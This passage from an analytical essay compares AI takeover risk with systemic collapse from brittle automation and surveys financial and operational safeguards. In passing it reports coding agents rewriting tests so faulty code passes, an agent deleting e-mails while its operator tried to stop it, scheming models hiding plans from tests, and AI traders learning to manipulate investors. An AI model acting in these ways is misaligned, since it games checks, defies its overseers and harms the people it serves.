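The comparison also depends on people recovering from a collapse. If a share *u* of collapses were permanent and as bad as a takeover, the average collapse would be as bad as 1 + 99*u* recoverable ones. With *u* at 1%, that is about 2, so a one-percentage-point cut in takeover risk offsets a rise of only about 50 points in collapse risk. With *u* at 10%, it offsets about 9 points. So even a small chance that a collapse is permanent can matter more than the damage from a typical one.

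A collapse could also make a takeover more likely, as in Christiano's scenario, where capable systems gain more from seizing control during a breakdown than from cooperating. If a takeover were 100 times as bad as an ordinary collapse, and each collapse brought a 5% chance of takeover, the expected harm from each collapse would be 1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6 times that of an ordinary one. A one-point cut in the original takeover risk would then offset a rise of about 17 points in the risk of collapse.

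A civilization that recovers from one collapse can suffer another, whereas a takeover can happen only once. If brittle automation made a collapse 15 percentage points more likely in each of ten decades, it would cause an average of 1.5 extra collapses, enough to outweigh a one-percentage-point reduction in takeover risk. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because survivors would have strong reasons to change how they used automation.

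### Harm by accident and harm on purpose

The argument that less capable AI is safer starts from the difference between a system that causes harm by accident and one that tries to cause it. Suppose a waterworks has a thousand valves, and opening one of them floods the town. A controller that opens a random valve whenever it makes a mistake will cause a flood once in every thousand mistakes, on average. A controller that was trying to flood the town would search for that valve, and a more capable one would find it sooner.

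*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* makes the same distinction with a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and the civilians did not. The post considers the first kind of drone much safer, since better aim would only make the second kind deadlier.

However, the post uses this example to warn against finding AI's mistakes reassuring. Language models invent answers partly because training rewards lucky guesses but not admitting ignorance. Coding agents sometimes rewrite a test so that faulty code passes it. These systems could have done what the user wanted, but training taught them to do something slightly different, so their poor results are weak evidence of poor ability. A reader objected that this definition of misalignment is broad enough to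 include ordinary software bugs.

The drone that identifies soldiers by their hats is brittle as well as misaligned. It would pass any test in which only soldiers wore hats, much as the skin-cancer program passed tests by relying on the ink around lesions. But it cannot plan, so it cannot hide its rule from its makers or stop them from correcting it. For takeover risk, the ability to plan matters more than whether the system has learned the wrong rule.

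Brittle failures are also usually visible and repairable. Stalled taxis block the street, and engineers can restart them. Zillow's losses took longer to appear, but its managers could still stop buying homes. Organizations that act on such warnings can prepare for larger failures.

In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), Kendiukhov doubts that AI companies will manage artificial superintelligence (ASI) competently, and lists several embarrassing incidents at leading ones. At OpenAI, a bug reversed the reward signal during training, so the model learned to write as much sexually explicit text as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only when the training run had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an AI agent to her e-mail. It began deleting messages despite her attempts to stop it, and she had to run to her computer to halt it.

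Kendiukhov concludes that an AI system only slightly better than people at the relevant work could cause a catastrophe if governments and companies ignored warnings, or if some people openly helped it. If so, limits on an AI's abilities protect people less than they would if the defenders were competent. One commenter replied that a disaster capable of killing everyone is much less likely without superintelligence. AI research also depends on chip factories and many other things, so a smaller disaster that caused a collapse but left survivors might stop AI development and thereby reduce the risk of takeover.

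### The valley of medium reliability

A system that often fails can be safer than one that rarely does, because people prepare for frequent failures. Cook's *The valley of medium reliability* gives satellite navigation as an example. Early devices made useful suggestions that nobody trusted blindly. Slightly better ones were more dangerous because drivers followed them when they should not have. Later devices were good enough to be less dangerous. Similarly, people on a flood plain buy flood insurance and people on a mountain don't need it, but those in between may go without because their homes have never flooded.

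Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* describes the same effect in self-driving cars, and notes that a 99.99% reliable system can be worse than a 99% reliable one. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake on one journey in 100, and its alert driver corrects all but one in 1,000 of these mistakes, so the car crashes once in 100,000 journeys. A more reliable car makes a dangerous mistake on one journey in 10,000, but its driver has stopped paying attention and corrects only half of the mistakes, so it crashes once in 20,000 journeys, five times as often. With the same inattentive driver, the second car would have to make a mistake only once in 50,000 journeys to be as safe as the first.

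Firms can enter the valley by cutting their buffers. A warehouse that stops working every month will keep spare stock and people who know how to load lorries by hand. One that has run smoothly for five years may have neither, even though its software has never been tested in a flood.

Cook also expects AI's remaining mistakes to become stranger as they become rarer, which makes them harder to prepare for. He once searched Amazon for a design book whose title he remembered fairly well, and the results included a clip-on rear-view mirror and a folding bed, which no bookshop assistant would have suggested. A reader pointed out that Cook had searched all of Amazon, and that a search limited to books gave more sensible results.

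Cook and Arbital give examples and reasoning but don't measure how deep the valley is or where it ends. Their argument counts against brittle automation that works well enough for people to rely on, but it also applies to modest improvements in adaptability. If a new stock program can handle four surprises out of five, its owner may dismiss the buyers who used to handle all five. A system's limitations protect people from this effect only if they make it too clumsy for anyone to depend on.

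### A pause that ends suddenly

If AI's fluid intelligence stopped improving for several years, a new design could still end the pause abruptly. The pause would therefore reduce takeover risk permanently only if people used the time well.

Redwood gives three reasons why misalignment risk rises with capability. Systems that can do more reasoning out of sight are more likely to develop and conceal aims of their own. People use more capable systems more and give them more access. More capable systems are also better at sabotaging work, escaping control and gaining power. Because these effects combine, Redwood expects risk to rise rapidly around the point where AI can replace a large share of human intellectual work.

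A long period of reliance on brittle AI could lead firms to grant some of that access earlier. During the pause, firms would connect language models to their payments, warehouses and machinery, and would get used to leaving the models unsupervised. If a supplier then replaced the model with a far more adaptable one, the new model might immediately receive all the old one's permissions. Gradual improvement would give people more chances to notice trouble and withdraw access.

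Suppose takeover risk would be 4% if fluid intelligence improved steadily and 5% if it paused for a long time and then jumped. If a takeover were 100 times as bad as a collapse, the pause would do as much harm as one certain collapse, before counting any failures of brittle systems during it. If people used the pause to develop better ways of supervising AI and the risk fell to 3%, the pause would do as much good as preventing one certain collapse. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 makes a long pause look doubtful, though.

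### Mistakes that change from run to run

More adaptable AI would most clearly reduce systemic risk if it stopped making serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied what kind of mistakes remain as models improve. They asked whether a capable model that fails will consistently pursue the wrong outcome or be a "hot mess" that does different things each time without furthering any goal.

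They gave the same model the same task at least 30 times in most experiments and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Suppose a warehouse should order 100 pallets. A model that always orders 120 has a squared error of 400, all from bias. A model that orders 80 half the time and 120 the other half also has a squared error of 400, but all from variance, because its average order is right. A model that orders 100 half the time and 120 the other half averages 110, so its bias² and variance are both 100.

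The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the model that always orders 120, 1 for the one that alternates around the right answer, and 0.5 for the last one. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities.

Their tests included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI system would respond to being disconnected. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all old by late 2026. Variance made up a larger share of a model's error the longer the model reasoned or the more actions it took, in every setting where they could measure this.

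Harder questions take longer, which could explain this result, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors were markedly less consistent in the longer attempts, although the two groups were about equally accurate. By contrast, telling a model to reason for longer improved performance and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes on general-knowledge questions. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to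 reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues predict from this that some future AI failures will resemble industrial accidents, and that AI will be less likely to pursue an unintended goal consistently. In their summary, they imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They add that a system could still competently pursue a badly chosen goal that its developers had trained into it.

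### The dispute over incoherence

Critics replied that the measure is a poor guide to whether a powerful AI system would be dangerous. Because incoherence is a ratio, a model that makes almost no mistakes can score as highly incoherent if its few mistakes are inconsistent, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores as perfectly coherent. A good poker player varies its play on purpose, and the measure would count some of that variation as incoherence.

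They also objected to the forecast. People and animals make more mistakes on harder tasks, and there is no obvious reason for errors caused by a hidden wrong goal to increase at the same rate, so a rising share of inconsistent errors is unsurprising. A small model's consistent errors often come from a lack of ability, so their decline is weak evidence about a much more capable model's goals. A scheming model might behave well in every test, and the errors it made there would not reveal its plans.

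One of the researchers answered that a model with an unintended goal should fail in a consistent direction, which would show up as bias. If its bad behaviour varied between copies and over time, the copies would at least find it harder to pursue a common plan. He also argued that trends measured in small models often continue in larger ones. But the researchers accepted that parts of their original summary had been careless, and revised it to say that incoherence concerns only the mix of errors and that its relationship with intelligence is inconsistent.

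The critics are right about takeover, because none of the tests gave a model both a reason to seize power and a realistic opportunity. The results therefore barely change the estimate of *p*<sub>T</sub>, but they are more useful as evidence about accidents. An agent that controls machinery for a day takes many actions, and small deviations can accumulate into a failure when nothing corrects them. Better reasoning may reduce the number of these failures without making the remaining ones easier to predict.

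Even so, the experiments did not test brittleness directly. They used questions from ordinary benchmarks and did not compare performance under familiar and changed conditions. A model could answer hard science questions erratically but perform consistently during a flood, or the reverse.

### Which mistakes cancel across copies

For a country that runs thousands of copies of a model, the division into bias and variance matters a great deal. If the run-to-run errors of *N* copies are independent, the squared error of their average is

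bias² + variance/*N*

Suppose each of 100 warehouses runs a copy that orders six pallets too many on average, with a standard deviation of eight. One warehouse's mean squared error is 36 + 64 = 100, most of it from variance. The factory that supplies all 100 receives orders for about 600 pallets too many, give or take 80. Bias is therefore the larger problem for the factory, which would otherwise face errors of only about 80 pallets.

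Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of science questions. When they averaged the probabilities from groups of up to 32 answers, variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. If an adaptable model's remaining mistakes were mostly random, they would therefore tend to cancel out, and the model would be less likely to push a whole supply chain the wrong way.

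This is consistent with the finding that more accurate models more often choose the same wrong answer. That finding comes from comparing different models, while Hägele and colleagues compared repeated runs of one model. A firm's model could vary more from run to run and still have the same average error as a rival's model.

Independent errors also do not always cancel out in practice. Orders to the same factory can offset one another, but keeping one warehouse dry does not undo flood damage at another. Several answers to an exam question are easy to average, but averaging is often impossible once an agent has acted, for example by opening a valve. Independent errors can also cause harm when later decisions build on them, as in the Beer Game, where identical games with identical customers led to very different orders.

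A change in conditions can also make many random failures happen at once. Suppose each of a thousand agents has a 1% chance of failing on an ordinary day, so about ten need help. A storm makes their work harder and raises each agent's independent chance of failing to 30%. About 300 then fail on the same day, each in its own way. Some of their ordering mistakes may cancel out, but the help desk, which has staff for ten requests, still receives about 300.

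### Speculators that plan ahead

Better planning can destabilize a market. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes simulations that the financial economist Itay Goldstein ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, in which AI speculators learn by trial and error. Each speculator keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every combination of market situation and action. After each trade, it blends the result into the matching estimate. If the old estimate is 50, the result is 100 and its weight is 10%, the new estimate is 55. The speculator usually takes the action with the highest estimated payoff but sometimes tries another, less often as it learns.

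In their study of simple learners, the speculators were algorithms that received information about an asset's value and traded on it. Trading aggressively moved the price and reduced the profit available to everyone, so a cartel would have traded less. The algorithms often did the same, without communicating. When prices contained little noise, they learned that an aggressive trade would push the price past a threshold and trigger aggressive trading by the others. When prices were very noisy, a few bad results led them to abandon aggressive trading altogether. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". In both cases, the market became less liquid and its prices less informative.

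*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarizes the results of a market simulation in which AI speculators could plan, anticipating how a trade now would change their opportunities later. The market also contained positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) reports that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate these investors.

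Suppose good news raises a share's true value from $100 to $110. The planning speculators buy together and push the price past $110. Feedback investors see the price rising and buy too, perhaps taking it to $125. The speculators then sell to them, and the price falls back to $110. The dollar figures are invented, but Goldstein describes the same sequence, ending in a "crash-like reversal". The speculators that only reacted to past results did not do this.

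Such a scheme is hard to sustain. According to Dou, once a large bubble has formed, the speculators no longer have an incentive to follow the joint plan. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator that abandons the plan. The planning algorithms overcame both problems, without messages or any shared intention, by learning rules that depended on the path of prices. When feedback trading was strong, they settled on strategies that made the market much more fragile.

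People can profit from trend followers without AI. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) cites an older result by De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann that rational speculators may amplify the effect of positive-feedback traders. The paper derives a similar result for AI agents that learn while trading on an automated exchange. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes a more general problem that arises when many agents learn at once. Each agent's learning changes the market that the others are trying to learn, so the market can become less stable even when every agent behaves sensibly.

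Goldstein argues that these experiments raise fewer doubts than laboratory studies of people, because being in a laboratory rather than a real market does not change how an algorithm behaves. But the simulated markets are much simpler than a stock exchange, and researchers cannot easily check the result in trading records, which don't show who uses which algorithm. The experiments show that planning can create fragility under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions occur.

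It also shows how agentic and systemic risk can overlap. The owners wanted profit, and the algorithms earned it in a way nobody asked for. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, doubts that the usual categories of AI disaster help much with cases like this. Under the definitions she examines, misuse means that people want the bad outcome, misalignment means that the AI wants it, and an accident is an error that nobody in power wanted. She imagines business-planning systems that give their owners what they want now while gradually accumulating resources at other people's expense. A crash caused by planning speculators is similarly hard to classify.

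The planning speculators were dangerous partly because they exploited investors who were not adaptable and followed a trend regardless of its cause. The instability was worst when there was a lot of this trend-following. Making only some participants more adaptable can therefore be worse than changing none of them.

### Coping with trouble and repairing it

In other settings, better reasoning makes a system steadier. *Ex Machina* simulates investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. As in a bank run, each withdrawal can leave less for those who stay. Simple trial-and-error learners coordinated well but withdrew too often, which made the fund more fragile. Language models accounted for how the investors' decisions affected one another and came closer to the decisions recommended in economic theory.

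The European Central Bank attributes the simple learners' mistake to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Suppose staying in the fund pays $1.20 nineteen times out of twenty and nothing otherwise, for an average of $1.14, while withdrawing always pays $1. A learner that gives each new result half the weight will cut its estimate for staying from $1.20 to $0.60 after one default. It then withdraws, and because it seldom experiments any more, it may take a long time to discover its mistake.

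A language model can reason about a situation without first experiencing every outcome. But the models in *Ex Machina* formed different beliefs about what others would do, which weakened coordination and made their behaviour harder to predict. The study used a stylized game with known rules, so it is better evidence about reasoning than about coping with a world that has changed.

Repair would be a more valuable use of adaptability. When Amazon's cloud failed, its engineers had to work out a remedy overnight. An AI system that did this within minutes could end many disruptions before people's buffers ran out. In the software tests used by Hägele and colleagues, agents can repair some reported faults when automated tests can check the result. But a failed attempt there only wastes time, whereas a wrong command during an outage may delete the records needed for recovery.

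*The demon of the gaps*, an essay on handling software failures, argues that AI tools probably won't solve the hardest outages, since even the best people struggle with them. In these outages, each engineer understands only part of the system, so the group has to combine its knowledge while the failure continues. The essay's conclusion does not follow, because a model that could read every team's records at once might avoid some of the coordination that makes the work hard for people. The model would still have trouble with knowledge that nobody had written down, and it might be unavailable if it ran on the cloud service that had failed.

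Such a tool would also need permission to change almost any part of the system at short notice, often before a person could check its reasoning. Redwood expects misaligned AI to be most dangerous under these conditions. A repair agent with fewer permissions would be safer but would have to wait for people when they were busiest.

### Whether the two risks trade off

In late 2026, takeover risk comes mainly from the most capable AI models and their successors, while much of the brittleness is in reordering rules, pump controllers and fleets of vehicles. Keeping a grocer's stock program simple does not make a laboratory's newest model less able to deceive people, so the world can face both risks at once. Reducing one risk also need not increase the other. For example, a minimum price in a trading program, or a comparison of incoming and outgoing orders at Knight Capital, would have prevented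 large losses without giving any machine the ability to plan.

The risks can also make each other worse. Speculators who plan ahead do more damage when many investors follow trends automatically. A capable system that sought power could take it more easily in a country already struggling with warehouse failures and blackouts.

An organization faces a trade-off when it gives a highly adaptable model control over something that many people depend on. Suppose that putting such models in charge of repairs would lower the probability of a systemic collapse from 3% to 1%. If a takeover is 100 times as bad as a collapse and people always recover from collapses, this is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000, to the risk of takeover. If one collapse in ten would be permanent, the limit rises to about 0.22 points, or one chance in 460. Redwood's guesses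 are far too rough to show whether a particular repair agent would be above or below either limit.

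## Safeguards and how each can fail

Many safeguards against joint failure are simple rules or spare capacity, and they act at different points. A trading halt, for example, breaks a feedback loop, while a full warehouse gives people more time to repair a fault. Like the systems they protect, most of these safeguards work best when few firms need them at once.

### Price limits on single shares

In June 2010, after a flash crash in which some shares sold for a cent, American exchanges began to pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price had moved 10% within five minutes. The pause began only after a bad trade had taken place, so one mistyped order could stop trading in a healthy company's shares.

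In April 2013 the exchanges began replacing these pauses with a system called Limit Up-Limit Down, which prevents bad trades. It sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, and no exchange may execute a trade outside it. For most of the day, the band is 5% either way for large companies' shares above $3 and 10% for most others above that price. A large company's share that has averaged $40 can therefore trade only between $38 and $42. If sellers are offering shares at $38 and buyers don't take them all within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes on every exchange. In 2010, by contrast, orders could move to exchanges that had not slowed down.

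The limits worked less well on 24 August 2015, when prices fell steeply at the opening after heavy losses in Asia. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds that day, many of them in funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but they could not work out that value while some of the shares were not trading. Some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

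### China's four-day circuit breaker

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares when an index falls far enough. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall stops it for the rest of the day (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*).

China chose tighter thresholds when it introduced its own circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that on 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% limit at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. They also report that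 on 7 January it reached the first limit at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the market opened, and the second at 9:58, about a minute after the pause ended. The regulator suspended the breaker from the next day.

The usual explanation is that traders rushed to sell before trading halted. An investor who needs cash by evening would normally spread a sale over the day, because selling everything at once lowers the price. If selling at once costs an extra $2,000 and failing to sell would cost $50,000, rushing makes sense once the chance of a halt exceeds 2,000/50,000, or 4%. Every investor who rushes pushes the index closer to the limit and so raises that chance for the others, which economists call the magnet effect.

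Jian and colleagues looked for this effect in index futures, comparing the last ten trading days before the circuit breaker took effect with the four days it was in force. They counted price jumps, meaning sudden moves too large for the market's recent volatility to explain. They found 13 jumps in 2,700 minutes (0.48%) before the breaker and 10 in 624 minutes (1.60%) under it, and the average jump under the breaker was more than twice as large. Jumps also became more likely as the index approached the 5% limit. They found no such relationship in a period without a breaker, even though the index moved far enough to have triggered one.

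Ten jumps in four days is thin evidence of a rush, and two other signs of one, higher ordinary volatility and a greater chance of a further fall, did not appear near the limit. The researchers also left out everything after the first halt on each day, so their result does not cover the last minute of trading on 7 January. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior* examined the stretch between the two limits and found no magnet effect there. The two findings are compatible, but the evidence of a rush is weakest for the most dramatic part of the episode.

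China's stock market circuit breaker probably did not start the fall in share prices. A spokesman for the Chinese regulator denied that it was the main reason for the slump but admitted that it had done more harm than good (Fortune, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016).

American data show a similar pattern. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found that volatility and trading both increased as the market neared the threshold for a trading halt, as their model had predicted. In the model, investors dislike holding shares that they may soon be unable to sell, so the price falls until someone else is willing to hold them. Chen told Vereckey that a volatile market such as China's needs wider limits than the American market, and that regulators should look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. The American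 breaker halted trading four times in ten days in March 2020, and Chen saw no obvious disorder beforehand.

A short trading pause gives traders less reason to rush. The pause that interrupted the fall in index futures in 2010 lasted five seconds, so a trader caught in it had little to lose by waiting.

### Different models and different suppliers

Using several suppliers makes customers less likely to fail together, but it does not make each customer's failures rarer. Suppose 100 banks depend on one supplier, which fails on 1% of days. Over 10,000 days, all the banks stop on 100 days. If half of them move to a second supplier that is equally reliable and fails independently, all 100 stop on only one day, but 50 of them stop on another 198 days. Each bank still stops on 100 days on average. The country benefits greatly if the working half can serve the other half's customers, but if losing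 50 banks is already a disaster, the number of disasters rises from 100 to 199.

Much of the gain disappears when the suppliers share a weakness. If half of each supplier's failures come from a cloud company that both rely on, all the banks still stop on about 50 days. The banks may not know about this dependency, because it appears in their suppliers' contracts, not their own.

Averaging AI models does not remove the errors they share, however many a firm uses. Combining different kinds of program may therefore help more than combining different brands of the same kind. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated fund in which trial-and-error learners and language models had different weaknesses. A firm can use such a difference by having a fixed rule check a language model's orders, but it must then maintain two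 systems.

### Updates that reach a few machines first

In a staged update, a company installs new software on a small share of its machines, watches them, and continues only if they keep working. This limits the damage from a fault that would affect many machines at once. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed 8.5 million computers. If the company had sent it to 1% of them first and then stopped, about 85,000 would have crashed.

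On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the web's traffic, made two changes to protect customers against a newly discovered security flaw. It released the first gradually. The second change turned off an internal testing tool. Cloudflare released it through a system that reaches the whole network within seconds, and the change triggered an old bug. The resulting outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

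Staging fails when the first machines updated never meet the conditions that cause the fault. A week's trial of a new pump controller in dry weather would not show how it behaves in a flood. Staging also takes time, a serious drawback for security updates. Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, pointed out in her speech *Agents of change* that attackers can study a published update to find the flaw it repairs and then attack anyone who has not installed it. A bank can reduce the risk of a break-in by updating everything at once, but it then risks a failure like the CrowdStrike crash.

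### Limits on orders

A limit on order size can stop a runaway program or a human error before anyone notices it. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but filled in the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. The bank's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell the shares over the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. European share prices dropped briefly.

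The trader had also dismissed a pop-up window with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible. The warnings failed, as they had at Knight Capital. The blocks worked, but Citigroup had none that would have rejected the whole order for being far too large. British regulators later fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

Limits are harder to set when a very large order might be right. A fixed budget helped language models in the Beer Game, but customer demand in that game only doubled. If a grocer's program may never order more than twice the usual amount of water, it cannot place runaway orders, but it also cannot supply a town whose water has become undrinkable. Someone who can raise the limit quickly has to be available whenever a request comes.

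### Spare stock

After the 2011 earthquake disrupted its supplies, Toyota had suppliers keep two to six months' worth of computer chips. When a worldwide chip shortage stopped production lines at other carmakers in early 2021, Toyota kept most of its factories running. But in August it announced that it would cut planned September output by about 40%, because the shortage had continued and COVID outbreaks in South-East Asia had closed parts factories.

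Toyota's stock lasted several months, which would have been ample for any of the software failures described so far but not for a longer shortage. Stockpiling can also worsen a shortage if firms wait until it begins and then all build up reserves at once. It is better to build reserves when demand is low, but that is also when the expense is hardest to justify.

### Working by hand

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours, long before the companies had repaired their control systems. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the companies still had enough people who knew how to use them.

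Skills fade at different rates. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Even pilots who rarely practised could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognizing failed instruments. A rehearsal in which staff only operate the manual controls would therefore miss the skills most likely to have faded. Brittle systems lack these same skills, which is the main reason for keeping people in reserve.

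Even well-trained people may be too slow, as British air traffic staff were when they had to enter flight plans by hand in 2023.

### What financial authorities proposed in 2026

At the start of 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the Bank of England for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected this description in April and said it was testing for herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once.

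Breeden gave more detail at a European Central Bank conference in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June. The Bank of England was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of AI agents lead to herding. She said the work could also explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also raised the possibility of building public policy objectives into the agents' goals. An agent might then sell less in a falling market, but its owner would lose money whenever rivals sold first.

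In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026), a speech at the same conference, Tobias Adrian, who leads the International Monetary Fund's work on financial surveillance, doubted that halts and kill switches would work everywhere. He warned that fast automated trading might spread from share and currency markets to assets that people trade privately. Those trades are harder to stop because they don't go through a central exchange. In July he wrote in the IMF's *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026) that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting to the same information. He wants supervisors to find out which strategies move together and to include the speed of AI in their stress tests.

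*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that autonomous trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity, the ready offers that let others buy and sell. If AI agents supply most of these offers, a kill switch that turns off only the agents also removes most of the offers, much as robotaxis that stopped for safety blocked the streets. A switch that stops all trading avoids this problem but could bring back the rush to trade before a halt that may have hurt China, especially if the agents can calculate how close the halt is.

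Breeden said that trading firms had so far used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, so there is still time to study these questions. But the authorities therefore have little real behaviour to observe, and their simulations will depend on guesses about which agents firms will use.

### Who pays

Firms often leave these safeguards out because other people bear most of the cost of a joint failure. For example, a food distributor might be able to hold spare stock for £1 million a year. Without the stock, a failure once in 20 years would cost the distributor £5 million and its customers £45 million. Holding the stock would therefore save them an average of £2.5 million a year between them, but only £250,000 of that would go to the distributor, so it would lose money. The distributor might hold more stock if it could charge high prices during the shortage, but laws and public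 anger often prevent that.

Liability can also fail as a safeguard when a contract caps it. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the CrowdStrike crash at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the contract capped CrowdStrike's liability in the single-digit millions. A supplier with that much protection has less reason to pay for careful updates, although a failure can still damage its reputation. Each customer has good reason to buy the best-known product, and none is charged for the extra danger created when so many buy it.

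Financial regulators have begun to supervise technology suppliers directly. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires banks and other financial firms to consider whether a contract would make them too dependent on one supplier, and to have a plan for leaving suppliers of important services. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named 19 suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these companies and make recommendations. A company that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months, or at most about two days' turnover in total.

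Britain's rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates. A year later it had designated none, and the Treasury Committee urged it to act. The Bank of England has since grown more concerned, and its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that AI is tying financial firms more closely together through common technologies and providers.

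Supervising a critical supplier should make it fail less often, but may also attract more customers to it. Adrian warns that regulators could make correlated failures more likely if they implicitly favour a small group of approved AI suppliers. If the harm from an outage grows with the square of the share of banks affected, a rule that halves how often a supplier fails but doubles its share of the banks doubles the expected harm.

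Breeden also suggested preparing for the failure. Regulators could require important firms to keep a completely separate backup system, or arrange for one bank to take over another's basic services, as Ukraine's banks have prepared to do since 2022. The second arrangement would spread the cost of spare capacity across the industry, but it works only if the bank that steps in does not depend on the supplier that failed.
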